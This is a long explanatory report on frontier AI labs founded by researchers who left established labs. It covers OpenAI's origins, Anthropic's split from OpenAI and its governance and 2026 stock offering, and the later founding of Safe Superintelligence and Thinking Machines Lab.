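# Frontier AI labs founded by researchers who left established labs

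## What counts as a frontier lab founded by departing researchers?

A frontier AI lab is an organisation that trains frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. People who had just left one such lab have repeatedly founded another. A group from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic's Claude models now compete with OpenAI's to be the most capable. Researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, and two former OpenAI executives started Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab over the next two years. Dozens more companies followed in 2025 and 2026. In this report, the parent lab is the established lab that the founders left, and the spinout is the new company. The parent lab normally neither owns nor controls the spinout, although in most industries the word "spinout" implies that the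 parent has a stake in the business.

### Frontier models and what they take to build

Lawmakers mostly define the frontier by compute, the processing power used to train and run a model. California defines a frontier model, according to its Department of Technology, as a foundation model (one trained broadly enough to serve many purposes) whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" at a tenth of that. Maldonado argues in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a fixed threshold becomes outdated. No model on the market had crossed 10^26 when a US executive order first used the figure in 2023. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, crossed it in February 2025, and the research institute Epoch AI projects more than 200 such models by 2030.

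A compute threshold can also exclude models that plainly belong. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, which would put it under California's threshold, while xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26. Yet GPT-5 scored slightly higher on Epoch's combined capability index, at 150.0 against 147.1. Epoch marks both compute figures as speculative, and the error ranges of the two scores overlap. Comparing a model with the best models of its time avoids both problems, though some borderline cases still require judgement.

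To train a language model, a lab runs huge amounts of text through a neural network on thousands of chips, adjusting the network's internal numbers so that it predicts the text better. It then trains the model further on tasks with feedback. The final run, which produces the released model, costs fairly little compared with the research before it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to final runs. The rest paid for smaller-scale experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. At MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, final runs took 22.6% and 12.3% of research compute spending.

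If most of the money goes towards learning which ideas work, a rival who already knows could repeat the result for a fraction of the cost. Denain and Wu have in mind knowledge gained from publications, rumours and copying a model's outputs. Researchers who change employers are another obvious source. The size of the saving is unclear. Companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share on final runs, and MiniMax does, but Z.ai hardly differs from OpenAI.

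Few people have this knowledge, so labs pay them highly. A 2024 Epoch AI study estimated that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, with hardware making up most of the rest. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had since offered individual researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and even billions. It also reported that Thinking Machines kept losing people despite having raised about $2 billion.

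Founders who leave an established lab cannot take its compute with them. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Those totals include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate what a newcomer needs to train a first model. Even so, Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) argued that the need for compute, data and tolerance for long losses favours incumbents such as Google, Microsoft and Meta. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that backs many of the new labs, now regards guaranteed access to chips over several years as a tighter constraint than capital.

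### The parent labs

Four organisations trained most of the founders.

Google Brain began in 2011 as a deep-learning team inside Google, co-founded by the engineer Jeff Dean. Its researchers played a large part in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Google merged the team with DeepMind in 2023.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) describes DeepMind as the first company whose primary mission was to build AI that could rival or exceed human intelligence. Its best-known early system, AlphaGo, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

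OpenAI started in San Francisco in December 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019. Its release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off the current boom in AI investment.

Facebook, now Meta, opened its research lab FAIR in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. FAIR published much of its work openly, and in 2023 it produced the first of Meta's Llama models, whose parameters other researchers could obtain and adapt.

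Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolab founders from DeepMind, above the total for the other three frontier labs in its comparison. "Neolab" is investors' and journalists' word for a research-first AI company of roughly 2024 to 2026, and the count depends on which companies Radical includes. Kahn calls neolabs the next generation of frontier AI companies, but for most of them "aspiring frontier lab" is more accurate until they have trained a competitive model.

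### Three tests

Press coverage tends to run together famous founders, large funding rounds and working models. Three tests keep them apart.

- The departure test: the leading founders came straight from a parent lab. A team that mixes such people with outsiders passes in part.
- The training test: the company trains its own general-purpose models. Adapting another company's model does not count, and neither does a model built for a single field or a plan to train one later.
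- The frontier test: the best of those models are at or near the frontier.

The "straight from" criterion should allow a little leeway on dates, because founders rarely resign on the same day their new company is incorporated. The DeepMind researcher David Silver clearly meets it, although Kahn found that an associate of his incorporated Ineffable Intelligence in November 2025 and that Silver became a director only in January 2026, after officially leaving DeepMind.

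A company can pass the departure test but fail the training test when its founders apply their skills to one industry. Dina (2026), in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*, reported that Wang, an OpenAI researcher, was in talks to raise $200 million at a $2 billion valuation for a drug-discovery company that had no name or product. Wang came directly from a frontier lab, but regardless of its valuation, a company built to find drugs is not competing to build the most capable general model.

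Mistral passes the departure and training tests but fails the frontier test. Its founders came from DeepMind and Meta, and it has trained general-purpose models since 2023, but those models score too low. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs the same evaluations on models from many companies, combines the results into a single index. Raschka (2026), who keeps a public gallery of model designs, recorded a score of 26.0 for Mistral Large 4 at the start of November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, rated across the same four categories of work, has 57 in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, and it is no longer OpenAI's newest model. Raschka cautions that the index rests mainly on English text tasks, which may understate a European company's models somewhat, but this seems unlikely to explain why Mistral's score is less than half of GPT-6 Astra's.

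xAI is a closer case because its standing depends on the measure. In March 2026 it ranked second on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between models' answers, with 1,495 points to Anthropic's 1,503 (Stanford HAI, 2026). A month later, Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.9 on Epoch's capability index, well behind GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3. By July, Grok 4.5 scored 76 on coding work, compared with the leader's 80 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). "Near the frontier" seems a fair, if slightly generous, description of xAI.

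Frontier status is also temporary. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for roughly a year after March 2023, and no model since has led for even a third as long. A lab that stops training large models, or merely slows down, can lose its frontier status within months, so any classification needs a date.

### OpenAI as an early split

The pattern is older than Anthropic. OpenAI began partly as a departure from Google, and its founders meant it as a counterweight to Google and DeepMind.

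The most important recruit was Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google Brain. Musk, who co-chaired OpenAI with Sam Altman, described the recruitment in April 2026 while testifying in his lawsuit over OpenAI's shift to a for-profit model. According to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, repeatedly urged Sutskever to stay, and Page never spoke to Musk again after Sutskever left.

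Musk testified that the idea for the lab came from conversations with Page, after which he decided a nonprofit was necessary (Michigan Public, 2026). Google led the field at the time through DeepMind. Page had called him a "specieist" for ranking humanity's survival above that of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Musk told the court that Google then had all the money, computers and talent. TechCentral.ie also reported that he wanted to counterbalance Google's dominance.

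Musk had reasons to tell it this way, since he was suing OpenAI and wanted recognition as its originator. He lost in May 2026 because the jury found that he had sued too late, so the verdict is little evidence of whether his version of the founding is right. But his opponents broadly agreed with him that Google was the rival to match. Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial* reported that OpenAI's lawyer accused Musk of wanting control for himself, but also defended the for-profit arm of 2019 as critical to buying compute and paying top scientists, so that OpenAI could keep up with Google's DeepMind.

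Early on, OpenAI had far fewer resources than DeepMind. Backers pledged $1 billion to OpenAI at its founding, but it had received only $133 million by 2021, according to tax filings. In 2017 it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses. DeepMind spent $442 million that year, about fourteen times OpenAI's total expenses.

OpenAI only partly passes the departure test. Altman was running the startup accelerator Y Combinator, Greg Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and several of the first researchers came from universities. The founders hired people away from Google one at a time, whereas Anthropic's founders had worked together at OpenAI and left as a group.

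### Lineages

The table lists the main companies outside China in date order. It shows a company as passing a test only where public evidence supports that, so labs with ambitions but no comparable model are listed only under "departure". "In part" means that the founding team included both people from parent labs and outsiders. The parent labs given for Periodic Labs and Humans& come from AESOP Academy (2026), a secondary summary. The newest entry, Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop, comes from AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, a news feed relaying the Financial Times.

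| Company | Founded or announced | Parent labs | Leading founders | Tests passed at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Google Brain | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever | Departure (in part), training, frontier |
| Cohere | 2019 | Google Brain | Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst, Ivan Zhang | Departure (in part), training |
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | Departure, training, frontier |
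| Character.AI | 2021 | Google Brain | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas | Departure |
| Inflection AI | 2022 | DeepMind, Google | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan, Reid Hoffman | Departure (in part) |
| Mistral | 2023 | DeepMind, Meta's FAIR | Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample, Timothée Lacroix | Departure, training |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 2023 | DeepMind, Google, OpenAI | Elon Musk, Igor Babuschkin | Departure (in part), training, frontier (near) |
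| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Levy, Daniel Gross | Departure (in part) |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | OpenAI | Mira Murati, Barret Zoph | Departure, training |
| Periodic Labs | 2025 | OpenAI, DeepMind | Liam Fedus, Ekin Dogus Cubuk | Departure |
| Humans& | 2025 | Anthropic, xAI | Andi Peng, Eric Zelikman | Departure (in part) |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 2025 | DeepMind | David Silver | Departure |
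| AMI Labs | 2025 | Meta's FAIR | Yann LeCun | Departure |
| Discovery Loop | 2026 | Google | Jeff Dean | Departure |

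## Why did Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI, and what did they build?

Anthropic is the only company in the table above that passes all three tests outright. Its seven co-founders are the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah, according to the company's share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The Amodeis left OpenAI around the end of 2020, and roughly a dozen colleagues followed.

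The group had done some of OpenAI's most important work. Dario Amodei was vice president of research and co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. Brown led the engineering of GPT-3. Daniela Amodei ran safety and policy, Clark worked on policy, and Olah studied what goes on inside neural networks, a field now called interpretability.

Kaplan, McCandlish and Dario Amodei also helped establish the scaling laws, which OpenAI published in January 2020. These describe how a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as developers add compute, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The loss follows a power law with an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. The trend held over many orders of magnitude, so a lab could estimate how well a much larger model would predict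 text before training it. OpenAI bet heavily on the trend continuing when it built GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2.

The founders had largely set OpenAI's technical direction, so doubts about it were not why they left. They expected bigger models to become far more capable, which gave them more reason than most to care about who would control those models.

### The falling-out

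Press reports from 2026 give the most detailed chronology. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* says Dario Amodei lost trust in some of OpenAI's leaders during 2017 and 2018, amid crises and departures that partly involved Elon Musk. According to eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman suggested raising money partly by selling Russia and China access to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most kinds of work). Dario reportedly considered this close to treason and nearly resigned. The eWeek article also says Sam Altman promised Dario that neither Brockman nor Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, would have authority over him, but Dario later learned of a private agreement that broke the promise.

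From about 2018 the quarrel turned to the language models. Dario kept Brockman off the GPT project, according to SmarterX, an AI training company, and Daniela, who co-led the project, offered to step down rather than let him join. In 2020 Altman called the siblings into a conference room and accused them of organising negative feedback about him to the board. The meeting ended in a shouting match. Dario then said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board and never worked with Brockman again. OpenAI rejected both conditions. According to SmarterX, he also wrote a memo arguing that the ideal AI company would be 75% public good and 25% market.

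The three summaries match so closely that they probably come from a single newspaper investigation, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. Much of the story also seems to depend on what people remembered five or more years later, when the two companies were competing for customers and preparing to sell shares to the public. eWeek says Dario left in 2021, while a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, says the group quit in 2020. Anthropic's founding in early 2021 probably explains the confusion.

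### What each side said at the time and later

OpenAI announced Dario's departure in friendly terms in late December 2020. It credited his work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and said that he and a handful of colleagues planned a new project, which would probably focus less on products and more on research. The announcement mentioned no dispute, but companies rarely mention one when an executive leaves, so the omission is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

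*Anthropic AI*, a page of Matuschak's working notes, quotes an early press report in which two unnamed people familiar with the split traced it to "differences over the group's direction" after Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. The notes also include the founders' own early statements. In May 2021 Anthropic described its goal as research towards "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", which it would then deploy for people's benefit. In March 2022 Daniela Amodei said the group had wanted to work together on a "focused kind of research bet", building systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on. These statements are close to the events, but they were meant to present a new company to investors and recruits, and they focus on what the founders wanted to build.

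In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei said it was false that the group left over the Microsoft deal or because they opposed commercialisation, since he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said the disagreement was about how to do such things, and that he thought it more productive to pursue his own vision than to argue with someone else's. In 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz more bluntly that a company's leaders have to be trustworthy people with sincere motives.

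His denial and the early press report can be reconciled, because someone can accept a deal in principle and still lose confidence in the person who negotiated it. Journalists who reconstructed the split say Dario Amodei took the possibility of AI devastating civilisation very seriously and thought Altman had not been open with colleagues about the terms of the Microsoft deal.

The sworn testimony from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI bears mostly indirectly on the 2020 departures. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified at the May 2026 trial that Altman "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. Sutskever said he had thought about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the board removed Altman in 2023. This makes the complaint about trust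 more credible, because people who had stayed at OpenAI came to share it. But both witnesses were describing a later period, and both had since founded rival companies.

In a pre-trial deposition that became public in November 2025, Sutskever said that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had wanted Brockman fired and had sought charge of all OpenAI's research, according to TBPN Digest's *Ilya Sutskever's deposition reveals OpenAI coup was rushed* (2025). A digest is a weak source for sworn testimony, and Sutskever had an interest here because he was chief scientist and Dario would have gained that control at his expense. But the claim matches the 2026 press accounts on the central point, that Dario would not work with Brockman.

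There was probably both a struggle for control and a real disagreement about safety. If Dario believed that the technology could be catastrophic and that Altman and Brockman were the wrong people to run it, it was natural for him to seek more power. An ambitious executive without those beliefs might have done the same. There is too little evidence from the time to say how much each contributed.

### The merger talks of November 2023

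Three years after the split, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed merging. The talks took place in November 2023, during the five days between the OpenAI board's firing of Altman and his return. Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever, then an OpenAI board member, testified that Anthropic initially expressed "excitement" about a merger, which could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he did not want the merger.

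Reuters had reported at the time that OpenAI's board approached Dario about both replacing Altman and merging the companies, and that he declined. Talks took place in both accounts, but Anthropic seems keener in Sutskever's. He was recalling the other side's mood about two years later, and he had opposed the deal, so "excitement" deserves some caution. The talks ended without a deal, and Altman returned after OpenAI's employees protested.

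### A purpose in the charter

Anthropic's founders tried to settle in advance who could overrule whom. The company is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly and for the long-term benefit of humanity.

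This allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them do so. Anthropic acknowledged in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the corporate form alone did not seem enough. Usually only stockholders can vote directors out, so directors who neglect the public purpose have little to fear from anyone else.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to fill this gap. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe a group of experts in AI and ethics who gradually gain the power to elect a majority of the board. All three had advised Anthropic on the design as outside lawyers, so their account is not independent. The Trust has no financial stake, but it holds one special share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

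The prospectus denies the trustees authority over strategy and daily management, as Popular AI noted, so they cannot veto the release of a model directly and have to work through the directors they choose. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post, loops (2026) found that the corporate charter also requires Anthropic to warn the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives the trustees' directors a chance to object.

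The Trust's majority on Anthropic's board depends on the trustees filling its seats. Jay Kreps, one of the Trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors from the Trust and three from the stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei could have prevailed over the Trust's directors with the support of the other two stockholder directors. The Trust lacked a majority for about five months, though it could have restored it at any time by appointing a replacement.

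### Control at the public offering

The November 2026 listing added a second centre of power. The prospectus and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describe five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | General matters, one vote per share, with at most 49.9% of the total | Yes |
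| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

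The co-founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, which fills the three board seats that the Trust does not. If they cannot form a majority, the vote is split in the same proportions as the Class A vote. Class F disappears once fewer than three of the seven co-founders have remained at Anthropic for 90 days. The board then divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. The Trust's share of board seats has no expiry date.

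Because the Trust controls most board seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and may skip some of the usual requirements. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on its nominating and governance committee, which most listed companies must reserve for independent directors.

Critics had long doubted that the Trust could resist Anthropic's stockholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the watchdog project AI Lab Watch, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had never shown publicly that it could do anything they disliked. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement. loops found no such mechanism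 in the charter and inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. On 22 October, the Wall Street Journal still called the Trust opaque, in an article that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements as exhibits to its prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). This answered much of the complaint about secrecy, but only after the company had a legal reason to disclose. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. If so, the Trust protects the company's purpose much better against outside investors than against the people who run the company. OpenAI's employees backed Altman against their board in 2023, so it is realistic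 to plan for a founder and staff uniting against a supervisory body.

Rijo found that employees also lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a rival. A researcher who left Anthropic for a competitor, as its founders left OpenAI, would therefore lose any say over Anthropic's future.

Who the trustees are matters as much as their formal powers. At the time of the filing they were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thought this looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This seems fair, since none of the four made a career in the technical study of AI risk. But trustees who mainly pick directors may need sound judgement more than technical expertise.

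### From $124 million to the stock market

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first announced round, in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded work on AI risk, led the round. The next large sum, about $500 million, came from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its bankruptcy estate took over the shares.

Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the FTX estate's stake at roughly 8% and says that institutional buyers bought it in 2024 for a reported $884 million. That sum seems to cover only the first of two sales, and the second brought in about $450 million more. The estate received well over twice what FTX had paid, but it sold very early. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of November 2026, 1% of Anthropic was worth $15 billion.

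Amazon and Google replaced FTX as the main backers. Amazon made much of its investment through convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares at a preset price. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) lists prices of about $2.09 and $5.05 a share for the notes Amazon bought in 2023 and 2024. At the offering price of $83, those shares were worth about 40 and 16 times as much. Notes of this kind also explain a loss of about $80 billion that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it owed to noteholders, and accounting rules treat that increase as a cost. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the same period.

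By the time Anthropic went public, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in it and Google about $23 billion. Citing the final prospectus, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. Google's stake includes $10 billion of stock it bought alongside the offering. Amazon's would rise to 23.6% if it converted all its remaining notes. These shares give neither company a vote.

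They do have other kinds of leverage. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. The total is about four and a half times what the two companies have invested. Anthropic also sells Claude through cloud companies' marketplaces, which keep a fee. Sales through these marketplaces rose from 11% of its revenue in 2023 to about 44% between January and September 2026. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all its investors, customers, distributors and competitors. It added that they might favour their own computing needs, or learn things about its business that would help their rival products.

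The chip designer Broadcom links finance and supply even more closely. Rijo found an agreement under which Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent for chips, so Anthropic receives no cash for the notes. Interest, normally 9% a year, is added to the debt, and Anthropic will eventually owe considerably more than the rent it deferred.

Financial investors put in large sums as revenue grew. Allocations' *Anthropic S-1 cap table* lists ICONIQ, Fidelity and Lightspeed among the investors in Series F, GIC, Coatue and D.E. Shaw in Series G, and Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia as co-leaders of Series H. Series H raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by late October and still held $131 billion of it, but had future compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. Those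 commitments far exceeded its cash, which largely explains why it wanted to sell more shares.

The offering took less than six months to arrange. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft to the US securities regulator on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026), published the full prospectus on 26 October and set the price on 18 November. The sale comprised 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total, and existing holders sold fewer than 24 million of those shares (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

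The final total was higher because the banks exercised an option to buy another 147 million shares. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported proceeds of $93.5 billion, with $91.6 billion going to the company and the rest to shareholders who sold stock. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of nonvoting stock at the same price. The sales totaled $119.5 billion, nearly a thousand times the size of the 2021 round.

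Each co-founder owned about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of that equity. Anthropic also placed about 5% of the company in its Public Benefit Fund, which can give to charities or otherwise support the company's mission. Fulfilling the pledges would not reduce the founders' control, because the Class F vote does not depend on how many ordinary shares they keep.

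Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes, and that its structure might lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. It also listed "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the dangers of the technology. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic, trying to sound like a normal company, still played down both the danger and how much it would be willing to sacrifice for safety.

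## What became of Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI almost two years before ChatGPT came out. The next big wave of departures followed a boardroom crisis there in November 2023, and two people at the centre of the crisis later founded their own labs. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has kept its work secret and released nothing. Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab has released four models since July 2026, but three of its co-founders left before the first one came out.

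### The board crisis and the departures of 2024

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever was one of the four directors behind the decision. He had compiled about 70 pages accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and he later testified that much of the material came from Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. The board made Murati interim chief executive, then replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Sutskever apologised publicly, and Altman got his job back.

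Sources disagree about how far this was a fight about safety. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) describes an ideological clash in which Sutskever wanted slower, safer development and Altman wanted a profit-oriented company. But the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted because trust had broken down, not over product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Still, Sutskever's documents were mostly about Altman's honesty. He also believed that OpenAI was neglecting safety for commercial opportunities, so the two complaints probably reinforced each other.

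Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. Jan Leike, who led the company's "superalignment" team with him, resigned within hours. The team studied how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the compute the company had secured by mid-2023. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, that his team had struggled to get compute, and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team, and by the end of the month Leike was leading similar research at Anthropic.

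Leike's criticism deserves more weight than most parting remarks. Until that month, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Altman dropped the clause after journalists exposed it. So polite farewells from before then are poor evidence that people left happy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who refused to sign when he left in April 2024, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI.

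Neither of these critics founded a rival lab; Leike joined an existing one and Kokotajlo started a nonprofit. Murati did found a rival, but she did not cite safety as a reason for leaving. She resigned in September 2024, saying she wanted time and space for her own exploration. The chief research officer, Bob McGrew, and a vice president of research, Barret Zoph, resigned the same day.

### Safe Superintelligence's single product

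Sutskever announced SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher, and Daniel Gross, an investor who had run AI projects at Apple. They planned to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, and to sell nothing before then. Fortune (2024) reported that the founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". According to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, Sutskever said he meant safe as in nuclear safety, not as in the "trust and safety" teams that moderate content for internet companies.

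SSI promised on its website to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead of them (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Having no customers is an advantage because it gives a lab less reason to rush out a half-tested product. But outsiders cannot check whether safety is ahead, because they have no model to test or papers to read.

Investors readily funded this plan. SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a $5 billion valuation, and another $2 billion the following spring in a round led by the investment firm Greenoaks. Reports put the new valuation at $30 billion in March and $32 billion in April, a difference that the $2 billion of new money may explain. The valuation had risen about sixfold in half a year, though the company had around 20 employees and no revenue. Investors were presumably paying mostly for Sutskever's record, which includes AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition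 network that led much of the field to take deep learning seriously.

Meta tried to buy SSI in the first half of 2025, but Sutskever refused. Gross, then chief executive, left for Meta's new superintelligence lab, and Sutskever took over his job. Sutskever later said that Gross was the only person from SSI to join Meta. *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on AI's future* (Stephen's Lighthouse, 2025), a second-hand summary, overstates this by saying that Gross was the only person to leave SSI at all.

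### What Sutskever has said about the research

Sutskever made that remark on 25 November 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and the interview is his fullest public account of SSI's direction. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he divided recent AI history into an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research from 2026. During the age of scaling, labs could rely on more data and compute to produce better models. Sutskever thinks this approach is reaching its limits and that the bottleneck is now ideas, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever*.

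His main evidence was that models do very well on tests but are unreliable in real use. He attributed this to poor generalisation. A person can learn a new skill from a few examples, but a model needs far more and may still fail when the task changes slightly. He also discussed value functions, which estimate how well a course of action is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing knows at once that the move was bad, while a system that learns only from final results has to finish the game first. Sutskever said SSI was taking a different technical approach from other labs but did not say what it was.

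A year later, his diagnosis looks doubtful, or at least premature. Models built largely by scaling existing methods kept improving quickly through 2026, both on tests and in real software work. He could still be right that some other method would learn far more efficiently, but SSI has made nothing public that helps settle this.

He also softened the plan to release nothing before superintelligence. He told Patel that even a "straight shot" would involve releasing the system gradually. He said that progress might take longer than expected and that there was value in the public seeing powerful AI at work. He forecast that AI that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. At the far end of that range, SSI would have to fund two decades of research without a product, which is also a financial reason to release earlier, though he did not put it in those terms.

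### Nvidia's money and the August rumour

In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it was investing in SSI and giving it access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform. NVIDIA (2026) called the investment "substantial" without giving a figure, and press reports put the planned amount at $5 billion. SSI said that the money would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months and that its research was now "worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). This is compatible with the interview eight months earlier if SSI had since found an idea it wanted to try on a big computer.

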